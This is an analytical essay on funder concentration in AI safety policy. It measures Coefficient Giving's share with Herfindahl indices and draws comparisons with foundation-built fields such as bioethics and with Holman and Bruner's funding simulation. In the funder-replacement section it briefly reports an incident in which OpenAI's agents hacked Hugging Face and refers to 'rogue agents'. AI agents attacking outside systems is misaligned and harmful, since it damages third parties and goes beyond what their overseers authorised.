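# What past foundation-built policy fields predict about concentrated funding of AI safety policy

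## Foundation-built fields and how concentrated AI safety funding is

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from a single source, usually a person, family or company, and spends most of it on grants to other organisations. American law requires it to pay out roughly five percent of its assets a year and limits how it may try to influence legislation and elections. Within those limits, its board chooses what to fund. A foundation has no voters or customers to satisfy, so it can fund a field of study years before a government or university would.

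Several policy fields are foundation-built, meaning that private foundations set out to create them and paid for most of their early posts, centres, training and meetings. The John M. Olin Foundation supported the spread of law and economics, the use of economics to study legal rules, through American law schools. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations did much to establish population studies after the Second World War. Foundations also funded much of the research on nuclear arms control, and the Gates Foundation paid for large studies of how to evaluate schoolteachers.

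Work on the safety of advanced AI has grown in a similar way, and one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gives far more than any other. How well the older cases predict what will happen in AI safety depends partly on how dominant that funder is, and measures of its dominance depend a good deal on what one counts.

Foundations use much the same tools to build each field. Fellowships let people early in their careers spend a year or two on the subject without giving up a salary. Professorships establish the subject in universities and bring it students. Centres gather enough specialists in one place that officials and journalists know whom to call, and conferences help scattered researchers meet and settle on common questions. An endowed chair survives if the foundation loses interest, because the foundation has already handed over the capital. Fellowships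 and grants for general support (money the recipient may spend as it sees fit) run out after a few years, and the recipient then has to ask again.

In their scholarly chapter on the movement's history, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff find most of this toolkit in AI safety: training for young researchers, conferences, fellowships and internships, academic research grants, and money to start new organisations. Funders also paid for online courses and web forums. No degree or professional credential in the subject existed when funding began, so grantmakers had to back people without the usual evidence of competence. The chapter does not list endowed chairs, and several of Coefficient's largest recent grants run for two or three years.

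### Policy work and technical work

Technical safety researchers work on AI systems themselves, looking for ways to make models more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned (roughly, pursuing what their developers intend). Those four terms come from My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, which describes Coefficient Giving's main AI programme. People in AI safety policy work on the laws, standards and institutions around AI systems.

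A Coefficient call for proposals on AI governance that closed in January 2026 gives a fair idea of the range. The notice *Request for Proposals* and the grants listing site Granted AI describe six areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the safety practices of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Typical grants ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year.

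Technical AI governance overlaps with both technical research and policy. It includes tests of what models can do and "compute governance", meaning control over the specialised chips that AI training needs. Designing a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is technical work, but a regulator may later write that test into a rule. This is one reason why funding totals for "AI safety" seldom split cleanly into policy and other work. According to Campos and Schiff, the AI safety movement worked mainly on technical questions until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then turned a large part of its attention to policy, with Open Philanthropy rapidly increasing its policy grants.

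### Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, traces the history of its main funder, Coefficient Giving, to 2007. That year Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which searches for unusually cost-effective charities. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff. Tuna explains in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple worked with GiveWell to create a separate research project, which they always meant to share with other donors. The project was first called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy, and is now Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Coefficient recommends where it should go.

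The new name reflected a move to work with more donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the money it directed from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. Its giving across all causes came to over $1 billion that year, so these other donors supplied about a fifth. The organisation has given away about $7 billion in total, most of it from the couple's fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

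Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made its first AI safety grants in 2015, when the field was tiny. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects early estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of Coefficient's early staff sympathised with them.) Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's cumulative grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Its funding has since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with the organisation on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed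 $352 million, more than its total grants to the field up to 2023.

Policy organisations receive much smaller sums than the biggest technical ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on standards, compute governance and international agreements, got a two-year grant of $11,510,081 in 2025, according to the copy of the grants database in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) got two grants totalling $2,995,207 early that year, per Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. Another GovAI grant, of $441,613, which Longterm Wiki dates to February 2025, was partly for a "talent pipeline" for people entering the field. Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab — AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks* lists a $200,000 grant to a group that drafts technical standards.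 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and the think tank RAND are recipients that have been established in Washington for longer.

Epoch AI is harder to classify because both researchers and officials use the data it publishes on AI progress. In 2026, Coefficient recommended $68 million for it over three years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new technical organisation for alignment research.

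### Measuring funder concentration

Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few independent decision-makers. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of the total, which doesn't reflect how the rest is divided. If the largest funder gives 60 percent, the measure is the same whether the other 40 percent comes from one funder or from forty giving 1 percent each.

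Economists who study market power use the Herfindahl index to take account of the rest. Write each funder's share as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, is the chance that two dollars drawn at random from the field's money came from the same funder. It equals 1 when a single funder pays for everything and 0.25 when four funders pay equally. Its inverse, 1/H, is the "effective number" of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same index. The 2023 merger guidelines from US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when H is above 0.18. Grants are not a market in the antitrust sense, but the threshold gives some idea of scale.

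The November 2026 edition of the bulletin has the numbers for a worked example. Its 2025 column mixes recorded grants with estimates, and its 2026 column gives Manifund's best guesses for the full year.

| Funder | What it is | 2025, $M | 2026 (expected), $M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz's money | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
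| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | 15 | 40 |
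| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science funder | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Open grant platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient's share for 2025 is 409/566, or 72 percent, which contributes 0.522 to the index when squared. The squared shares of the other funders are 0.011 for Longview, 0.004 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 0.003 for Macroscopic and about 0.001 for the rest combined. The index is therefore 0.54, and the effective number of funders is 1.8. Although the field has eight active donors, its money is about as concentrated as if two equal donors supplied it.

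Nearly all of that index comes from the largest funder's squared share. With that share at 72 percent, H can range only from 0.52, if many small donors supply the rest, to 0.60, if a single donor does. The index therefore adds little to the plain percentage as long as one funder is this large.

On the 2026 estimates, Coefficient's share drops to 54 percent, the index falls to 0.33, and the effective number rises to 3.0. These estimates change quickly. In August 2026, when the estimate for Longview was $350 million and Astralis was not included, the same calculation gave 56 percent, 0.38 and 2.6. On both sets of estimates, the field looks less concentrated than a year earlier, because the other funders' combined giving grew faster than Coefficient's, which itself more than doubled. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation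 had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders. Beckers, who committed €50 million in September, is a partial exception.

Neither number shows whether a given organisation could replace its main funder. The replacement test is whether any other funder could become the organisation's largest backer if the present one left. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab. A successor would have to find about $35 million a year, which is over half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute in 2026 and more than twice the largest grant that Macroscopic makes. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money, but a replacement also has to be acceptable. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked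 the AI company Hugging Face, and a lab that does such work could hardly depend on a foundation whose wealth is OpenAI stock. That perhaps leaves Longview's donors.

Individual policy groups pass the test more easily. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy costs Coefficient under $6 million a year, which Longview or Macroscopic could cover. The small funds could not, because the Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000 and BlueDot's grants stop at $200,000. Replacing Coefficient for every grantee at once would be much harder. The other listed funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did in 2025, and on the 2026 estimates they would have to give 2.2 times as much.

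In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient (CG), answered a reader who asked why good organisations still lacked money when Coefficient had so much. One reason he gave was that some of these organisations want to diversify their funding and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money."

### Weaknesses in the figures

The table counts some money twice. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's own grants appear in a separate row. Lightcone Commons draws on money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. Astralis Foundation shares a call for proposals worth about $10 million, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with Macroscopic. The call is about what countries other than the United States and China can do. These overlaps are small compared with the total of $1.85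 billion.

It is harder to decide which funders count as separate. Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and about $5 million for Lightcone's first round. His fortune also funds Coefficient, and adding these sums to Coefficient's total raises its share from 54 to 56 percent. If funders are instead separated by who picks the grantees, the sums should stay with the two programmes, which use their own panels of evaluators. However, Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of them with billions to give, so its judgement guides some grants that look independent. The fortunes may be linked too, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth both depend heavily on AI. The count of three effective funders therefore probably overstates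 how many funders are independent.

Grants that are unpublished or published late affect the totals more than double counting does. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public lists, $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, which may not all be for AI work. The total on the second list fell by $12 million in two weeks as Coefficient re-dated or reclassified grants. On 1 November, the two lists together showed only $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone, and they did not include the $160 million for Resolution. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Astralis's $100 million comes from a job posting. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it gave out more than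 $30 million in its first 18 months, so part of the apparent fall in concentration is due to missing data.

The $1 billion expected from Coefficient in 2026 outweighs everything else in the column, but it is hard to reconcile with the organisation's total giving. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year. Roughly half of that is for GiveWell's recommended health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, which leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare, housing and scientific research. Biosecurity alone had received more than $150 million by September. Coefficient Giving's website gives the $1 billion as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together, which would leave $850 million or less for AI. Its September post, however, lists more than $1 billion for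 AI work and counts biosecurity separately.

Much of the conflict probably comes from mixing commitments with grants already made. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, confirms the $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's charities for 2026, but reports only about $373 million in grants by the end of November. If the $2 billion refers to grants made, it leaves room for $1 billion of AI money. The $2 billion figure may also be too low. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith around the end of August that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as last year, and last year's total was over $1 billion. Some of the AI money is also for later years, as with the Redwood and Epoch grants. The $1 billion AI figure is credible for commitments, but much less so for money that grantees will have spent by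 December.

The measures do not depend on this. The listed funders other than Coefficient total $852 million, so Coefficient accounts for at least half of the total unless its own figure is below $852 million.

| Assumption | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, Coefficient at $351M | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
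| 2026, Coefficient at $850M | 50% | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Including or excluding the OpenAI Foundation changes the 2026 result more than any other choice. There is a case for excluding it from any count of policy funding, because its AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people, and because many policy groups want to regulate the company it partly owns.

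The table also omits money that reaches AI policy by other routes. Governments and companies pay for some safety research directly. The Future of Life Institute, an older advocacy group, made $7 million of grants in 2025. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to AI politics, counts $44.4 million in election spending from political committees in the AI safety and "AI populist" camps during the 2026 midterms. Including this money would not change Coefficient's rank among philanthropic funders.

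### The Weiss-Blatt map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the movement, has spent years tracing the money behind groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier total of more than $1 billion, from donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. In her October 2026 map, Coefficient accounts for about 71 percent of a $2.88 billion total.

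That figure and the 72 percent for 2025 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. A total of $2.88 billion is larger than any single year's giving, so it must cover many years. The earlier total already combined money for studying extreme risk with money for reducing it, and it included Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed in 2022 and who gives nothing now. Coefficient's part of the new total would be about $2 billion, but the AI figures published by Campos and Schiff and by Coefficient add up to only about $850 million through 2025. Reaching $2 billion by October would require either very large commitments in 2026 or grants from outside AI safety proper, such as support for effective altruist organisations, which Berger says Coefficient funds heavily. The total probably includes both.

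Cumulative shares of funding are the better guide to who built the field, and so to whether AI safety should be grouped with law and economics or with population studies. Yearly figures are more useful for judging which funders' withdrawal could hurt the field today.

### Policy work alone

None of these totals isolates policy funding, and no published figure appears to. *Announcing Trace* introduces the closest substitute, a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants since 2003, which users can break down by cause area. But Manifund, which runs Trace, warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, which may be wrong, and that some fund totals are guesses. Any estimate of policy's share based on Trace would have both problems, along with the difficulty of classifying work such as model testing that is only partly policy.

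Coefficient's share of AI safety policy money in 2026 may well be somewhat below the 54 percent in the table, though a few large unpublished grants would be enough to reverse that. Its biggest known grants of 2026 went to technical research, while several smaller funders lean towards policy. AI governance is Macroscopic's only named AI programme, Astralis funds governance capacity in Europe and Asia, and Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws and speed limits on AI development. That would make policy funding less concentrated than funding for the field as a whole. However, Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and the outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund cited institutional friction over policy-adjacent grants as part of the reason for closing it. Coefficient is also expanding in policy, and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

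## What history can and cannot predict about a funder's influence

Most effects of concentrated funding in AI safety policy have had little time to appear, so forecasts about them lean on older fields that foundations built. The argument from history has three premises:

1. Past fields with a main funder (one source that gave far more than any other and that many organisations could not replace) showed certain patterns in what they studied, whom they sent into government and how outsiders reacted.
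2. The funder caused those patterns.
3. AI safety policy resembles those fields in the respects that matter.

If all three premises are true, similar patterns are likely in AI safety policy. But someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 percent sure that all three are true.

### The 2017 study of early field growth

Open Philanthropy looked into this history itself when it was starting to fund research on AI risk. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examined how young fields grew and what philanthropists did for them. Muehlhauser took candidate fields from his employer's earlier notes on philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose among them mainly by how much a field resembled AI risk research, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and whether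 good sources on the field existed.

| Field | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Several foundations and a federal agency | Took over much of medical ethics from doctors |
| Cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of revival) | Largely philanthropists | About 250 people frozen since the 1960s |
| Molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) | Largely philanthropists | Missed out on federal nanotechnology money in 2003 |
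| Neoliberalism | Few large donors, many with business interests | Dominant in US and UK economic policy by about 1980 |
| Conservative legal movement | Few foundations, plus companies | Won a firm place in law schools and courts |
| American geriatrics | John A. Hartford Foundation, among others | Grew much faster than it otherwise would have |
| American environmentalism | Mostly members and small donors | Won major laws in the 1960s and 1970s |
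| Animal advocacy | Mostly members and small donors | Won some laws and company pledges |

Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories, but he looked closely only at bioethics. He warned that his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be wrong.

Muehlhauser's main finding was that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods of building a field, and that these "often work". The methods included workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships for academic fields, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy. The Hartford Foundation's work on geriatrics, the medical care of old people, was typical. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, for everything from doctoral research to getting questions about old age into medical licensing exams. Some of the projects disappointed, but the programme as a whole seemed to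 work. Muehlhauser's "often" is an impression, because he did not count how many such programmes fail.

He also contrasted fields that a few large funders grew with fields that relied on many small ones. Neoliberals and geriatricians had backers who could pursue a strategy for decades. Environmentalism grew more by accident. Foundations gave seed money to nearly all the new environmental groups of the 1960s and early 1970s, but they had almost nothing to do with most of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. The big environmental groups played almost no part in passing the National Environmental Policy Act, which later became one of their most important legal tools.

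The number of funders may not fully explain these differences, because the fields also differed in who gained from their ideas. Free-market policies benefit large companies and their owners, who can pay to promote them, while wilderness protection often costs those companies and owners money. Muehlhauser therefore doubted that other movements could copy the neoliberals' methods with the same success.

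A more basic limit is that the study is about how fields grow and contains little on whether funding changed researchers' conclusions. Only one part of one case, law and economics within the conservative legal movement, clearly had a single dominant private funder for decades.

### Bioethics

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. For most of the twentieth century, American doctors settled these questions among themselves. The American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its principles according to conscience, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, then prompted an ethical debate. The profession mostly regarded the debate as a distraction, and theologians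 and philosophers took it up. Muehlhauser, following the historian Robert Baker, attributes this transfer of authority largely to the profession's neglect.

Doctors still resisted. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on medicine and ethics. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him the commission would insult American doctors, according to the notes Open Philanthropy published with the study.

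Foundations paid for much of the alternative. The Rockefeller Foundation, John D. Rockefeller III and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, helped fund the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. Two years later, the Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that the field received $10 million to $20 million in early funding through the 1970s, and thinks this funding probably played a major role in a revolution in medical ethics.

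One easily traced path from the money to policy runs through the philosopher Tom Beauchamp. The Kennedy Institute gave him an office, a secretary and research assistants. In December 1976 he agreed to join the staff of a national commission on human experiments, and he became the main writer of its Belmont Report, which set out principles for all such research. At the same time he was writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress, another professor at the institute. Medical schools were beginning to require ethics courses, and by 1984, 84 percent did. Doctors had written no textbook for these courses, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* met that need.

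But government created much of the demand. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018) reports that the law that set up the commission allowed no more than five scientists or doctors among its eleven members. A 1983 survey of larger hospitals found ethics committees in only 4.3 percent of them. A later presidential commission published a model bill for setting up such committees, and by 1985, 60 percent of hospitals had one. No foundation could have produced that increase alone, although foundation-supported bioethicists were available when officials wanted advice.

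### Selection on success

Bioethics is in the historical record because it succeeded. Drawing lessons only from successes, known as selection on success, can make useless methods look effective. Suppose foundations use fellowships and conferences to try to build 40 fields, and ten of the fields grow. A historian who studied only those ten would find fellowships and conferences in every case and might well credit them for the growth, although the 30 failed fields had them too.

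The error of choosing cases by their outcome can change a study's results. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome. Her conclusions differed from the originals in all three.

Some of Muehlhauser's candidates came from a casebook of 100 of the "highest-achieving" foundation initiatives since 1900. Holden Karnofsky had already reviewed the casebook for GiveWell in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), objecting that it contained no failures and was too quick to credit foundations. For example, it implied that Rockefeller-funded population studies had slowed population growth. Choosing fields with good sources also biases the sample toward successes, because few people write histories of fields that failed early.

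Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology partly correct for this, since both stayed small despite decades of philanthropic support. Their advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser could not tell whether this held the two fields back or their ideas were unworkable.

Eugenics is a more troubling omission. Rockefeller and Carnegie money supported it from early in the twentieth century, according to *Philanthropy's Brave New World*, an opinion piece from Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. Eugenics lost popularity in the 1930s and nearly died out after the Holocaust, but a study of early field growth written in 1920 could have listed it as a success.

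The small number of cases is a separate problem. Five fields could all show a pattern that holds in only 55 percent of such fields. This would happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05) if the fields were chosen at random, which Muehlhauser's were not.

Defenders of the historical argument can answer part of this. AI safety has already grown, so nobody needs older cases to show that grants can build it. The open questions are about how a main funder affects an established field, and fields that never became established offer little help with those. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that debates about such bias sometimes get bogged down in disagreements and misunderstandings over how to define the outcome and the proper frame of comparison. A different bias probably remains, though, because historians and critics have more reason to write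 about a funder whose influence was conspicuous or notorious than about one that paid for a field and changed little else.

### The missing comparison

Proving that a funder caused a pattern requires knowing what the field would have become without the money. Muehlhauser thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly, but said it was hard to know. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in their history of the field, thought it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. They did not separate the two sources, and knew of no data that would allow a comparison. Foundations may also favour fields that are about to grow anyway.

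Policy philanthropy in general has the same gap. Karnofsky asked several experts for systematic research across many attempts to change policy, and concluded in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* that there was none. The largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to check. For example, advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades before the American health care reform of 2010, and nobody can say which spending made a difference.

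Even a funder's aims can stay in dispute for decades. *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility* describes a long argument over a Rockefeller fund for the social sciences. The sociologist Martin Bulmer thought the fund's purposes were mainly scientific, while Donald Fisher saw political ones.

Britain gives a rough idea of how bioethics might have developed without the American foundations. British doctors kept control of medical ethics through the 1970s, then lost much of it to philosophers and lawyers in the 1980s and 1990s. Chadwick and Wilson attribute the change largely to governments that wanted outside scrutiny of the professions, and to university budget cuts that pushed philosophers towards practical subjects. In their account, large charitable funders such as the Wellcome Trust appear mainly as later supporters of university centres. This suggests that outsiders would eventually have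 gained a say in American medicine even without Rockefeller and Kennedy money.

The content of the field differed more. Most prominent British bioethicists rejected the approach of Beauchamp and Childress, which dominated in the United States. Foundation money may therefore have affected when doctors lost authority and whose ideas replaced theirs more than whether they lost it. Britain is an imperfect control, because Ian Kennedy, the lawyer who led the campaign there, had come across bioethics while teaching in the United States.

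A change in a funder's terms offers better evidence, because the field can be compared before and after. In the 1990s the Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for "ethical, legal and social issues". European funders copied the idea, and according to Chadwick and Wilson their money did much to bring social scientists into bioethics. Some social scientists were already moving that way, so the money does not explain the whole shift. But the case supports the more general claim in *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* that how people organise and fund bioethical work affects what counts as bioethics. Judging the effect of one change by one funder takes much less guesswork than judging whether a funder made the whole field what it is.

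### How AI safety differs from the older fields

Muehlhauser picked his cases because they resembled a small research field in 2016. Ten years later, AI safety policy has more money and more powerful opponents, and it is changing faster.

Neoliberals came to power about four decades after their first meeting in 1938. But Campos and Schiff point out that a technical breakthrough can make an AI research direction or policy proposal obsolete, which discourages long commitments. A new professorship may take too long to have an effect, so funders have more reason to pay for people who can advise officials now. Coefficient's August 2026 commitment of $352 million is also well above what the early funders of bioethics spent in more than a decade, even after adjusting for inflation.

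The AI industry is rich, and regulation could cost it a great deal. None of Muehlhauser's eight cases clearly combines a few large donors with opposition from an industry like that. Tobacco control is a closer match. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began a programme against smoking in 1991 and eventually spent about $700 million on it, funding policy research, young researchers and a campaign group. Karnofsky reports the foundation's own estimate of 5.3 to 14.2 million fewer smokers, which he had not checked. The case at least shows that a foundation can fund work against a wealthy industry for many years.

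The tobacco comparison breaks down because the AI funders have their own ties to the companies concerned. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to work on AI risk. The institute's founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and he became that company's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff warn that close ties may keep the movement's core organisations from funding work that industry leaders would find too hostile. The ties have also helped the movement win allies, including the heads of leading AI companies, who signed a 2023 statement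 on the risk of extinction from AI.

Universities also play a smaller part in AI safety than they did in bioethics. *Bioethics Centers* reports that almost all of the dozens of bioethics centres that followed the first two were in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem. A research summary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions among the community's core activities. A university can offer researchers a salary and a reputation that do not depend on the main funder, so the funder's judgement probably counts for more where universities play a smaller part.

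These differences weaken some predictions from history but not others. People who need grants have a reason to propose work that the funder wants, whether the subject is geriatrics or AI. Forecasts about careers that take 30 years to mature apply poorly to AI. Political attacks are probably more likely than they were in bioethics, because AI companies can afford to pay for them.

### What would count as a successful prediction

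A useful prediction names a change that should appear if the main funder matters and not otherwise. "Money will influence AI safety policy" is too vague to be proven wrong. The best tests compare similar people or groups with and without Coefficient's money, and the same group before and after its funding changed.

| What history predicts | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
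|---|---|---|
| Agenda effect: the funder changes which questions and policies people study | Grantees switch topics after the funder does, while other groups do not | Both switch together, for instance after a major AI incident |
| Personnel pipeline: funded training and placements lead people into government | Fellows get policy jobs more often than applicants who narrowly missed a place | Both get such jobs equally often |
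| Conclusion effect: the funder changes answers to the same question | Researchers' answers move towards the funder's view after a grant, and those of similar researchers do not | Answers stay the same, or both groups move together |
| Lower perceived legitimacy: outsiders doubt that the field is an honest and proper voice on policy | People trust the same finding less once they learn who paid | Learning who paid makes no difference |
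| Backlash: opponents organise politically and use the funding as a charge | Hearings, bills or campaigns attack the funder by name | Opponents attack the policies and ignore the money |

Funders can choose researchers who already agree with them, which can shift a field's views without changing anyone's mind. Because of this selection effect, a difference in views between funded and unfunded researchers would not be enough to show that funding changed what they concluded. Showing that would require evidence of what the researchers thought before they were funded.

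The older cases can help predict the direction of an effect, but they are too few and too different to predict its size. They also give some idea of timing. Bioethics went from its first centre to the Belmont Report in nine years. On the same schedule, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened with Open Philanthropy's money in 2019, should have a visible influence on policy by about 2028. A change in the funder's priorities should show in grantees' work sooner, within about one round of renewals, because many AI policy grants last two or three years.

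## How a main funder shapes which policies get studied

A funder can have an agenda effect, changing which questions and policies people study, without anyone producing bad work. Suppose a foundation pays for ten honest and correct studies of export controls on AI chips and none of liability law. A legislator who wants to act on AI will then find ten worked-out proposals about chips and nothing about liability.

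A conclusion effect is a change in the answers to the same question. It would occur if two equally able groups studied export controls and the foundation's money made one group more favourable to them than the other. Researchers have measured such effects mostly in medicine. An agenda effect, a change in which policies get studied, can occur without the funder or the researchers noticing it, and it doesn't require a deal as bribery does, where someone knowingly takes money for a particular answer.

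Uneven funding can also change what a field believes over time, as the funder keeps renewing the grants of people who hold one view. Philosophers of science have studied this selection effect with computer simulations.

### Honest researchers with uneven funding

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so many cardiologists in the late 1970s believed that drugs to suppress them would save lives. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and his group counted deaths. This took years and cost far more than the method used by Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

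Drug companies paid researchers who used the quick test. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The manufacturers also arranged a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, and Morganroth chaired it. He had held the same views before any company paid him. The quick test gradually became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

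Holman and Bruner's simulation has 20 researchers who compare giving a drug with giving no treatment. Patients recover 45 percent of the time with the drug and 50 percent without it. The researchers do not know this, and their methods differ, so a lenient test may make the drug look better than it is. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Each researcher runs trials of the option that currently looks better to them, starting at between 50 and 100 trials a round.
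2. Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three or so percentage points better than it is.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying researcher k is Eₖ / (E₁ + … + Eₙ), where E is the number of trials each person runs.

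The extra trials therefore both add favourable evidence now and make the favoured researcher more likely to train the next generation. Even 20 extra trials a round made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and 100 made it less likely still. The money had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method. Variety of method usually protects a field against error, but here it let the company choose which researchers to favour.

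Adding an independent funder could make things worse. In a simulation, a science agency that supported the most productive researchers often picked people whose productivity came from company money. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded trials when judging applicants. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also held federal grants. A new AI funder that looks for groups with many publications and experienced staff could repeat the mistake, since Coefficient Giving has paid for many of those publications and staff.

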